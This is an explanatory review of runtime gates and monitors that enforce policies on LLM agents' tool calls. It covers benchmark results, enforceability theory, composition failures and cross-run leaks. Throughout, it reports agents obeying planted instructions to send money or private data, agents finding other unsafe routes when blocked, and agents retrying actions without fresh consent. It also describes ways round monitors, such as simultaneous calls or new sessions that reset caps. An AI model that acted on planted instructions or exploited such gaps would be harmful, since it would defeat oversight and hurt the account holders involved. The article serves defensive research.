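Mistranslation is a wider problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Which facts a gate should trust

NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's claims. If a malicious document leads the agent to claim that the account holder has approved a payment, that claim does not change what the gate has recorded.

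A confirmation covers only one attempted change. In one recorded case, a customer agreed to a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking. The gate rejected the second attempt. This rule is strict, but it stops an agent from gradually changing a booking that the customer approved only once.

Whether a missing fact blocks a call depends on how the rule is phrased. "Block if the ticket is basic economy" lets the call through when the gate does not have the ticket type, whereas "Block until the customer has confirmed" stops the call when no confirmation is on record. NOMOS therefore prefers the second form for confirmations and authorisations.

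Yu and colleagues measured violations with hand-written rules that were separate from the gate. With the gate, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The size of the drop depends partly on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the gate reduces the rate from 36.8% to 2.6% in airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail.

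A gate could also reduce violations by stopping the agent from doing anything. In the airline tasks, the agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. It still completed more tasks with the gate, 47.6% instead of 39.2%, although this gain could be chance. The agent improved more clearly at solving the same task repeatedly. Retail success hardly changed.

The gate takes about three microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues also tested a language model that reads the whole conversation before each change. Agents completed about as many tasks with the main version of this check as with the gate, but the conversations took 74% longer.

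The restriction on sources matters most when someone is trying to deceive the agent. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named or who already appear in the transaction history. Planted instructions succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none of the 288 runs with it. In eight of those 288 runs, the agent still responded to the planted instruction by paying someone in the transaction history, which the rule permits. The restriction also interferes more with legitimate work in settings such as office chat, where agents often have to contact people they have only read about.

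### Contracts and verified plans

Rejecting a bad call does not give the agent a good alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by checking a plan before the agent calls any tool. Each tool has a contract made up of a precondition that the inputs must satisfy, such as a payment being positive, and a postcondition that the tool guarantees afterwards, such as returning a confirmation number. Further rules cover sequences of calls, for example "before cancelling a reservation, check that no flight on it has been flown".

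The agent writes its plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. Suppose the plan for a cancellation is to look up the reservation, calculate its age and cancel it if it is less than 24 hours old. SOTERIA passes this plan to Dafny, a program that tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. The proof fails because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown. The agent receives the failed rule, adds the missing step and submits the plan again. To keep plans short, He and colleagues provide verified sub-plans for common procedures. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries with these sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

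The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call as it happens. The monitor uses the results of the agent's earlier lookups, whereas the gates of Reddy and colleagues query the database themselves. If the agent has not made the necessary lookup, the monitor rejects the call and names the missing step. This also works when the monitor has no access to the database, provided the facts have not changed since the lookup. After each call, the monitor stops the run if the result does not match the tool's postcondition, because the proof depends on the tool working as described.

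In 207 tasks with four different models, He and colleagues found no rule violations, but they counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Their cancellation rule accepts any insured booking, even though the policy also requires a covered reason. The perfect score therefore means that the agents followed the formal rules, which don't fully match the airline's policy.

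The gains in completed tasks are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, but each task was attempted only once. In five repeated runs with a smaller model and fewer planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and a simpler rule monitor 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Verified plans may help some agents a great deal, but for most models they cost two to four times as much as the alternatives in the airline tasks, and it is not yet clear how often they are worth it.

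### What can play the part of a physical law

Most of the rules above are one company's policy, but some invariants hold in almost any well-run software system. Although these are less firm than the physical laws behind a water tank's detector, a gate can test whether a tool call would break them.

| Invariant | Condition | A call that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced ledger | In every transaction, debits equal credits | Add $100 to one account without taking it from another |
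| Referential integrity | Every record that another record refers to exists | Delete a customer who still has open orders |
| Quota | Amount in use + amount requested ≤ limit | Request 40 processors when 70 of 100 are in use |
| Remaining copies | Copies now − copies deleted ≥ minimum | Delete two of three backups when the minimum is two |

The danger in the last row is not visible in the call itself. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a command that prunes a database and is unsafe only because there is no adequate backup. A gate for this rule must count only restorable backups, since a corrupted file does not help.

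Databases can enforce referential integrity themselves, and accounting software normally rejects unbalanced entries. A separate gate is more useful for conditions that span several systems, such as a database in one place and its backups in another. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) suggests deriving invariants from an organisation's policy rules and the preconditions of its processes, and listing the parts of the state that each invariant depends on. Developers can also use that list to see which records the gate must be able to read.

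Even a strict invariant usually rules out less than a physical law does. For example, checking that debits equal credits won't catch an agent paying $500 to a thief, because the check doesn't cover who should receive the money.

A record that the agent cannot change is the nearest equivalent to a second sensor. A company can compare its ledger with the bank's statement, or its stock database with a warehouse count. These comparisons can reveal a false record, but they usually happen after the agent has acted.

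Some actions have no useful invariant to check. An email with the company's customer list attached leaves every database consistent, whether it goes to the auditor or to a competitor. The same is true of publishing a confidential document or accepting bad terms in a negotiation. A gate for such actions has to use facts about the request, such as whether the user named the recipient, or require a person to approve the call.

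## Which rules can be enforced before an action takes effect

A gate has to allow or block each call before the agent's next actions are known, so it cannot enforce some rules, however good its records are. The rule "Never cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown" depends only on facts that exist when the agent proposes the cancellation. But a gate cannot enforce "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because it has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether a confirmation will come.

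### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of monitors that follow a single run of a program and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes definite at some point in a single run. If *P* is the set of acceptable runs and *σ*[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of a run *σ*, then

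$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that no continuation *τ* can make acceptable.

A monitor has information about only one run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares several runs, as some rules about information leaks do. It also has no information about the future, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have repaired it. Finally, it can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

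One of Schneider's examples is the rule "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it forbids sending in the second. Whether a rule about waiting for a shared resource is a safety property depends on whether it sets a time limit. "Nobody waits more than ten minutes for the printer" is a safety property, because the violation is definite once ten minutes have passed. "Nobody is denied the printer forever" is not, because someone who has waited a week might still get the printer in the next minute.

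However, some safety properties cannot be enforced because they depend on events that a monitor can detect but not prevent, such as the passing of ten minutes. Basin and colleagues (2012) therefore refine Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. For example, it can enforce "send no messages after reading a file" in place of "do not leak the file", but this also blocks messages unrelated to the file. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property.

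### Holding a payment back until the confirmation

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied edit automata, monitors that can stop a run and can also hold an action back and release it later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the payment rule to compare edit automata with gates for AI agents. An edit automaton holds each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases it. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never happens, so the rule is satisfied either way.

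Suppose a rule requires every payment to be followed by a confirmation. A gate has to allow or block the payment when the agent proposes it, before any confirmation could occur. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an acceptable run in which the confirmation would have followed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has already been sent. Letting the gate replace one action with another doesn't help, because an equivalent payment creates the same problem and any other action changes what the agent was entitled to do.

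Ray attributes the loss of enforcement power to irreversibility. The need for an immediate decision also matters, because even an irreversible payment can wait in a queue. But an agent usually needs the result of a call before it can continue, and a gate has no result to return while it holds the payment.

Developers can often avoid the problem by redesigning the tool. A payment tool could create only a draft, and a second tool could send the money. The rule then becomes "send no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce. Adding a deadline would not work as well. "Every payment must be confirmed within 24 hours" is also a safety property, but a gate can't prevent the deadline from passing or make the customer reply.

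### The exact limit for a gate

Ray requires two things of a gate. It must never let a forbidden history happen, whatever the agent proposes, and it must not block or change anything in a run that obeys the rule. Without the second requirement, blocking everything would count as a solution. Ray proves that a gate in front of irreversible actions can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories its memory can recognise. (The rule must also permit at least one run.)

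Such a gate keeps a summary of the history in memory and blocks any proposed action that would make the history unacceptable. A run can break a safety property only through an action of this kind, so the gate catches every violation.

The proof that no gate can do more uses an endless run that breaks the rule, even though it could have continued acceptably from any point. For example, if every payment must eventually be confirmed, the run could be a payment followed forever by other actions, with no confirmation. The gate has to allow each step because the run might still turn out to be acceptable, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

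In this theorem, the gate's memory consists of a fixed number of internal states, a fixed number of stored values (such as the name of the authenticated customer), and counters, including a separate one for each recipient or other key. The gate needs counters to add up payments, which it cannot do with stored values alone. The theorem also assumes that the gate has correct answers to any factual questions in the rule. This is reasonable for "is this amount over $500?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?", where a judge will make mistakes. Ray analyses the resulting false blocks separately.

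### A daily cap on transfers

One of Ray's examples limits the total that an agent may transfer to each recipient in a day. The gate keeps a counter *s* for each combination of recipient *k* and day *w*. It allows a transfer of amount *v* if

$$s_{k,w} + v \le c$$

where *c* is the cap, and then adds *v* to the counter. With a cap of $1,000, a series of transfers could go as follows.

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Total if allowed | Decision |
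|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00, $600 to Alice | Alice, Monday: $0 | $600 | Allow |
| Monday 11:00, $700 to Bob | Bob, Monday: $0 | $700 | Allow |
| Monday 14:00, $500 to Alice | Alice, Monday: $600 | $1,100 | Block |
| Monday 15:00, $400 to Alice | Alice, Monday: $600 | $1,000 | Allow |
| Tuesday 00:05, $900 to Alice | Alice, Tuesday: $0 | $900 | Allow |

The blocked transfer leaves Alice's counter at $600, because no money moved. On Tuesday the gate starts a new counter, so it never has to reset an old one. The date must come from a trusted clock, or the agent could get a fresh allowance by claiming that a new day had begun.

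Alice receives $1,900 in a little over 14 hours without breaking the rule. A cap on any 24-hour period would block the last transfer, but the gate would have to store the time of each payment instead of a single total.

### Can a rule set ever block anything?

Before installing a set of rules, a developer might want to know whether it can ever block an action, because a set that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

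This is because two such counters can carry out any computation. A single counter can store several numbers as exponents of primes. For example, 72 = 2³ × 3² stores the numbers 3 and 2. To increase the stored 3 to 4, the machine doubles the counter to 144 = 2⁴ × 3². It does this by repeatedly subtracting one from the counter and adding two to the other, until the first reaches zero. Similar steps can subtract, test and copy numbers, which is all a computer program needs.

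Ray turns any program for such a machine into a rule set. Each time the agent acts, the rules carry out one instruction, and they forbid the action that would end the program. The rule set therefore blocks something only if the program would eventually stop. No algorithm can determine this for all programs, so none can predict for every such rule set whether it will ever block an action. A gate could still enforce the rules, since it only has to carry out one instruction at a time.

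Spending caps avoid this difficulty because their counters only go up. Once a total exceeds $1,000, it stays above $1,000, so an analysis can treat all larger totals as the same. In whole dollars, it has to consider only 1,002 values (0 to 1,000, and "more than 1,000"). Recipients also don't affect one another's counters, so if the rule can block a transfer to anyone, it can do so in a run with a single recipient. This leaves a finite number of cases to search. A rule such as "send nothing after the user revokes access" is even simpler because it needs only a yes-or-no flag that never changes back.

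The search needs moderate memory, but it could take a long time for a large rule set. It also requires rules that compare each counter only with fixed numbers. The rule "Total refunds must not exceed total payments" compares two counters, and although both only go up, the difference between them can go up or down. Rules that allow such comparisons can be as powerful as rules with counters that decrease.

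### Agent-C and rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. The rules can also refer to current records. In one retail task, a customer asks to return a camera and gives the order number, and the agent proposes to look up the order. The rule requires that an earlier call identified the customer by email and that this customer owns the order.

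Agent-C adds the proposed lookup to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true, then searches for a continuation that obeys the rules. None exists here, because no later call can put an identification before the lookup. Agent-C therefore discards the lookup and makes the model generate another call. It can back up to the tool's name and continue from there if the model's internal probabilities are available, but with commercial models it has to prompt again.

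Agent-C also discards the call if Z3 finds no answer within two minutes. This can happen because the rule language lets formulas multiply whole numbers, and no program can solve every formula of that kind.

Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it", which have the same form as the payment rule. Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent can still close it later. If the agent then tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The proof that finished runs obey the rules covers only runs that end without this error. An error at the end may be good enough for a file, because another program can close it afterwards, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible payment.

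Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark described earlier. A task counts as completed only if the agent broke no rule. In each cell, the percentage before the arrow is for the agent without a guard.

| Agent and tasks | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
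| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |

As with SOTERIA, the perfect scores mostly confirm that Agent-C enforces its own formal rules. Completion rates doubled for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, but rose by only two to five points for stronger models. Qwen3-32B completed slightly more of the airline tasks (39%) with a simpler rule monitor than with Agent-C, but the monitor let violations through in about a fifth of the runs.

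In another 17 retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on ordinary tasks with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds instead of 333.

The rules about customer consent are weaker than the table suggests. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's approval, and the rules require that record. An agent that called the tool without asking the customer would apparently satisfy them.

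### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon's service for running agents, AgentCore, offers a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools, records requests and results, and checks each new request against them. Developers write the rules for these checks in Dogwood, an extension of the access-control language Cedar, according to *Temporal policies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A rule can require that an event happened within a certain period, count events, or add up amounts. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more, so the gateway allows two transfers of 1,000 and denies the third.

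These totals apply to a single session, a group of requests with the same ID. The calling program chooses the ID, and AWS warns that the program can reset the totals by starting a new session. A rule can cover at most the past 24 hours. If a developer adds or changes a temporal rule, the gateway ends all active sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history. A company that needs a firm daily cap would therefore have to keep the total somewhere else, for example in the payment system.

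Simultaneous calls can also get past a rule. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request is checked, so all three go through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then denies one of them.

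AWS's example of a one-time approval seems to have the same weakness. It allows a transfer if no other transfer has *completed* since the latest approval, so two simultaneous transfers could both use the same approval.

Cedar's tools for analysing rules in advance do not work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS created a separate language. Ray's result suggests such analysis is possible for caps with a fixed daily total, but it does not directly cover AWS's totals, which fall as old transfers leave the time window. AWS also plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. The gateway could report a violation of such a rule at the end of a session, but could not prevent one by blocking calls. AWS's guide explains how to measure the delay that temporal rules add but gives no figures.

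### Agenra and permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a gate with a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. In the main example, an agent has permission to send Alice the public part of a private report once. The gate checks that the text is classified as public, that the address came from the company directory, and that the permission has not been used.

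Agenra uses up the permission before the mail tool runs and never restores it. This is strict, but a mail server can report an error after the message has gone out, and restoring the permission would then allow a second copy. Agenra also handles one call at a time, so simultaneous requests cannot use the same permission.

Permissions with a limited number of uses make policies hard to change. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the permission for B is listed first. A developer widens that permission to "A or B, once". Agenra always uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the widened permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can use the other permission to delete A again, which the original policy forbade.

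A better method for choosing which permission to count an action against would not always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B, the other covers A or C, and the agent asks for A. Counting A against either permission could block the agent's next request, because the gate has to choose before the agent asks for B or C.

Agenra therefore includes a check that compares two versions of a policy and tries to prove that every sequence of calls allowed by the old version still works under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 policy changes they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. The check does not establish that a change is safe. For example, it approves raising the limit on emails from one to two, because everything that worked before still works.

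The gate is fast. Whole tasks of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds, including the tools but not the language model. Searching in advance for forbidden sequences is much slower. For the report task, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching sequences of up to eight events took more than two and a half minutes.

In live trials, attackers planted instructions to send Alice the whole private report. Without a guard, an agent based on the model Qwen sent it in 15 of 20 runs, and one based on Hermes sent it in 1 of 20. Neither agent sent it with Agenra in place, but a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand worked just as well. The attacks also disrupted the agents' legitimate work. Qwen completed 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes 10, with or without a guard. Trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks showed no security benefit, because the attacks failed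 even without a guard.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Proofs about a gate cover only the rules that someone has written. The proofs for Agenra also assume that the surrounding Python code passes on the right call and that the tools work as described. If someone has tampered with the company directory, Agenra will enforce the rule correctly, but the report will still go to the wrong address.

A policy can easily omit a rule it needs. The original policy for the report task required the text sent to Alice to be public but did not require it to come from the report, so an agent could have sent her unrelated public text. No attack in the live trials exploited this gap. But when Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured in those trials, the policy allowed five that sent the wrong text, while the hand-written guard blocked all five.

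They then added a rule that the text must come from the step that extracts the report's public fields. This blocked all five calls, but an agent could still run that step on text supplied by an attacker and send the result. Another rule, that the step's input must be the private report, closes this gap. Neither rule was part of the policy in the live trials.

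## How permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

A composition failure is a set or sequence of individually permitted actions whose combined result is forbidden. In a constructed example, a company has three copies of its customer database: the primary that its software uses, a replica that a second server keeps up to date, and a snapshot from the previous night. An agent that manages storage is permitted to delete each of them, because each deletion is sometimes right. For example, it may delete an old primary once the replica has taken over. The company also has an invariant that at least one restorable copy must remain.

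One afternoon, the agent finds a reason to delete each copy. The replica looks idle, the snapshot is out of date, and, according to a ticket, the primary's server is due for replacement.

| Proposed deletion | Permission table | Copies left if it goes ahead | Gate with the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Allow | 2 | Allow |
| Snapshot | Allow | 1 | Allow |
| Primary | Allow | 0 | Block |

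With only the permission table, the company loses its data. The gate blocks the third deletion and would block whichever deletion came last, so none of the three is dangerous on its own. A stricter table could protect the data by never letting the agent delete the primary, but then the agent could not retire an old primary.

This gate can count the copies that exist now instead of keeping a history, because every deletion changes that number. Many composition failures leave no such trace in the current records, so the checker has to keep its own history.

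Some evidence suggests that failures involving several tools are common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. But Wu and colleagues were looking for multi-tool vulnerabilities, so the share among all vulnerabilities is probably lower.

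### Order and running totals

Some failures happen because a check runs too early. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that refers applicants to a manager if their losses over the past five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the application correctly passes the check and goes on to an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check. The remedy is to repeat the check on the final total, just before the insurer commits to the quote.

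Software development has a similar problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a gate that stops a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scanners have checked every recent edit. The gate has to store the order of edits and scans, because a scan is only useful if it covers the final version of the code.

Catching other failures requires a running total. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the single-purchase limit, but they add up to $270. A counter like the one for the transfer cap described earlier would stop the third purchase.

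### The origin of data

A file's contents can make it forbidden to send even when its name and recipient look fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note trick the agent into writing the raw invoice rows to a file, report.csv, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and the call doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

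Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each file's ancestry. When the agent writes a file, that file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. The monitor counts every input because any of them may have left something in the file. This can cause false alarms but avoids losing track of sensitive data. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor checks the file's ancestry against the user's original restriction.

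In tests on two small models, with 120 malicious runs each, the gate reduced the number of runs with forbidden effects from 52 to 6 for the first model and from 58 to 7 for the second. Completed harmless tasks also fell, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for the first model and from 110 to 106 for the second. The malicious runs repeat 24 attack designs, so they are not 120 independent attacks.

Most of the detection depends on the stored history. In a separate test on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor found 86%. It found 60% without the links between files, and only 20% without any accumulated state. When some events were missing from the logs, detection fell to 64%, and agents completed only 77% of the harmless tasks because the gate blocks calls it cannot evaluate.

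Showing the history to a person also helps, but less reliably. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny proposed actions, half of which were violations. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the violations. Those who saw the user's restriction and a complete log approved 32.5%. A third group saw the same facts plus a sentence stating the combined effect, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. For violations that passed through several intermediate steps, each of these two groups approved 7 of 30.

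A check that relies on a number can fail if earlier steps have changed that number. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer whose software sends an application to a senior underwriter if it has three or more material exceptions. The first agent finds four. Later steps merge two addresses, remove a loss as a duplicate and classify a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. Each decision is defensible, but only one exception is left, so no senior underwriter reviews the application. To catch this, the check would have to recount the exceptions from the original documents. That is impossible if an earlier step has deleted the evidence, and unreliable if the recount uses a language model that makes the same judgements as the first one. Kurady and colleagues propose a detector for such cases but report no experiments.

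### Delegated authority

When one agent hands work to another, the checker also has to record what the user authorised. Suppose a user asks for a draft reply to a customer. A planning agent tells an email agent to "deal with the customer's message", and the email agent, which has permission to send email, sends a reply. Neither agent misused a tool, but the user never authorised sending anything.

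*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for such failures, uses the principle that delegation may copy or narrow the user's authority but never widen it. Its tasks contain no attacker, but restrictions weaken or disappear as agents restate the task to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents created by other agents. The new agents should generally receive a subset of their creator's permissions. This rule would not help in the email example if the planning agent was allowed to send email for other tasks. The gate would need to trace the permission for this message back to the user.

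### What each monitor can detect

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, work out how much information a monitor needs to detect each kind of failure. They arrange monitors in levels, each of which adds information to what the previous level has.

| Level | What the monitor gains | Failure it can now detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Only the proposed action | None of the eight |
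| P1 | An estimate of what the user wants | Actions outside the task |
| P2 | Labels on data and purposes | Use of data labelled for another purpose |
| P3 | A graph of where data came from | Results derived from forbidden sources |
| P4 | The user's consent to each action | A single disclosure without consent |
| P5 | Delegated authority and its renewal | Use of authority that needed fresh approval |
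| P5+ | Running records of intent and consent | Disclosures that exceed the consent only in total |
| P6 | Movement of data between domains | Labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs of the same agent | Disclosures that depend on information the purpose doesn't cover |

Pandey and colleagues checked the ladder with AL-SYNTH, a program that searches for the shortest failure a given monitor would miss. An exhaustive search of small models matched AL-SYNTH's results for all 72 combinations of level and failure. The order of the middle levels depends on how they chose to divide up the failures, but P7 is needed however the failures are divided.

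They also placed six existing safeguards on the ladder, based on their published designs and without running the code. None of the six compares one run with another. Asking a person to approve each tool call would detect none of the eight failures, while the two most capable systems, Fides and SAFEFLOW, would detect seven.

A live experiment tested the failure at level P5+ with an agent based on Qwen3-30B. In the agent's calendar task, every disclosure was acceptable by itself, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, a difference that could easily be chance. It never disclosed too much with a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure.

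The cumulative guard also blocked none of 120 harmless runs. As with Agent-C, its perfect score mostly shows that it enforces its own rule. The more informative result is that the purpose guard prevented almost none of these failures. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never disclosed too much even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

### A leak that appears only when runs are compared

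The failure at level P7 is harder to detect. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share which slots are free. The assistant may use the fact that a slot is busy, but not the reason. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable on its own. But if the reason caused the difference, the offer reveals something about the interview.

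Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on every pair of runs *t* and *t′*:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{task}(t)=\text{task}(t') \;\land\; D(\text{context}(t))=D(\text{context}(t'))\\ &\quad\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{output}(t))=\alpha(\text{output}(t'))\end{aligned}$$

*D* extracts the part of the context the assistant may use, which here is whether each slot is free. *α* extracts the part of the output that matters, such as the slots offered, and ignores differences in wording. The rule therefore requires the assistant to make the same offer whenever the task and the free slots are the same.

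A monitor that receives only one run can compare that run only with itself. The task, the free slots and the offer are then identical on both sides, so every run meets the condition, including both runs in the example. Flagging any run would therefore be a false alarm, so a single-run monitor that never raises false alarms detects none of these leaks. A more intelligent monitor would not help, because the necessary information is not in the run.

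The gate had to decide too soon under the payment rule described earlier, but here it would have nothing to detect even if it waited until the run was over.

The proof applies only to monitors that never raise false alarms. A monitor that tolerates them could stop the leak by blocking every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but this would also stop nearly all the useful work. Developers can also compare runs, either during operation or in an offline audit with invented calendars. Often the best solution is to give the program that writes the offer only the list of free slots, so that the reasons cannot influence what it writes. This adds a step and gives up any legitimate benefit from knowing the reasons.

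Comparing two runs is not conclusive either, because language models often respond differently to the same input. An assistant that chose between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin would leak nothing, but its choices would differ in half of all pairs of runs. An auditor therefore has to compare how often each slot appears across many runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent.

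### Nine models as judges, and one that did not leak

Pandey and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the calendar leak. Each model judged 30 cases, made up of ten versions of the scenario repeated three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The other, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of 30 leaking cases, but it also did so in 1 of 30 harmless cases, so it was probably slightly cautious in general. All nine models blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider, every time.

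The results changed when the models received both runs together. Eight models, this time including Kimi-K2.6, identified the leak in all 30 cases, while Llama-4-Maverick identified it in 17. This supports the claim that the missing information was the obstacle. It doesn't establish that the models would make good auditors, because Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs. The two runs in a single pair could also have differed by chance.

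A stronger agent showed no such leak. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reason for a busy slot did not affect which slots the agent offered, which puts the true leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. The agent also passed ten trials with a planted instruction and ten with narrow consent, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 26% for each. An initial analysis had wrongly found a leak because the software counted a word that happened to vary between the two conditions, even though the slots on offer were identical. This error shows how much the results depend on choosing *α* correctly.

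Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and their formal models small. The live tests of agents cover only a few models, and the nine judges were not acting as agents. For a realistic workflow, someone would also have to decide what information each purpose allows, and that can take considerable judgement. They have not measured how often such leaks occur in real work with many tools.

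### A graph of what influenced each action

A checker can detect most composition failures within a single run if it keeps the right information. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, stores this information in a graph. It first appeared in February 2026 as PCAS and was renamed in the October revision. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow runs from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced that action.

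One rule blocks an external email if both untrusted content and sensitive data have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a document from a supplier, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. FORGE marks the document as untrusted and the file as sensitive. The rule passes each mark to every later event that depends on the marked one, directly or through intermediate steps. The email carries both marks, so FORGE blocks it.

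A chronological log would be less precise when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a malicious web page while another writes an unrelated email, the page comes earlier in the log, but no arrow leads from it to the email. FORGE can therefore allow the email without ignoring the page.

In a small test, an agent received planted instructions to email secret merger plans to an attacker. With only a written warning in its prompt, the agent sent them in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed the harmless task each time.

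The graph also worked across agents in MALADE, a system in which five specialised agents look for links between drugs and health outcomes. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and approval in one session did not carry over to another. In 15 trials, 40 unauthorised requests went through without FORGE and none did with it. All 15 answers were correct either way. FORGE lengthened the average trial from 59 to 67 seconds, because agents often asked for approval only after it had refused their attempt to read the labels.

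*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the original PCAS raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%. The October revision also reports task completion on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

The results on AgentDojo show that this kind of tracking can have downsides. All the agents in the table below received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

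| Additional guard | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A list of tools, chosen by a language model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, with rules about each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |
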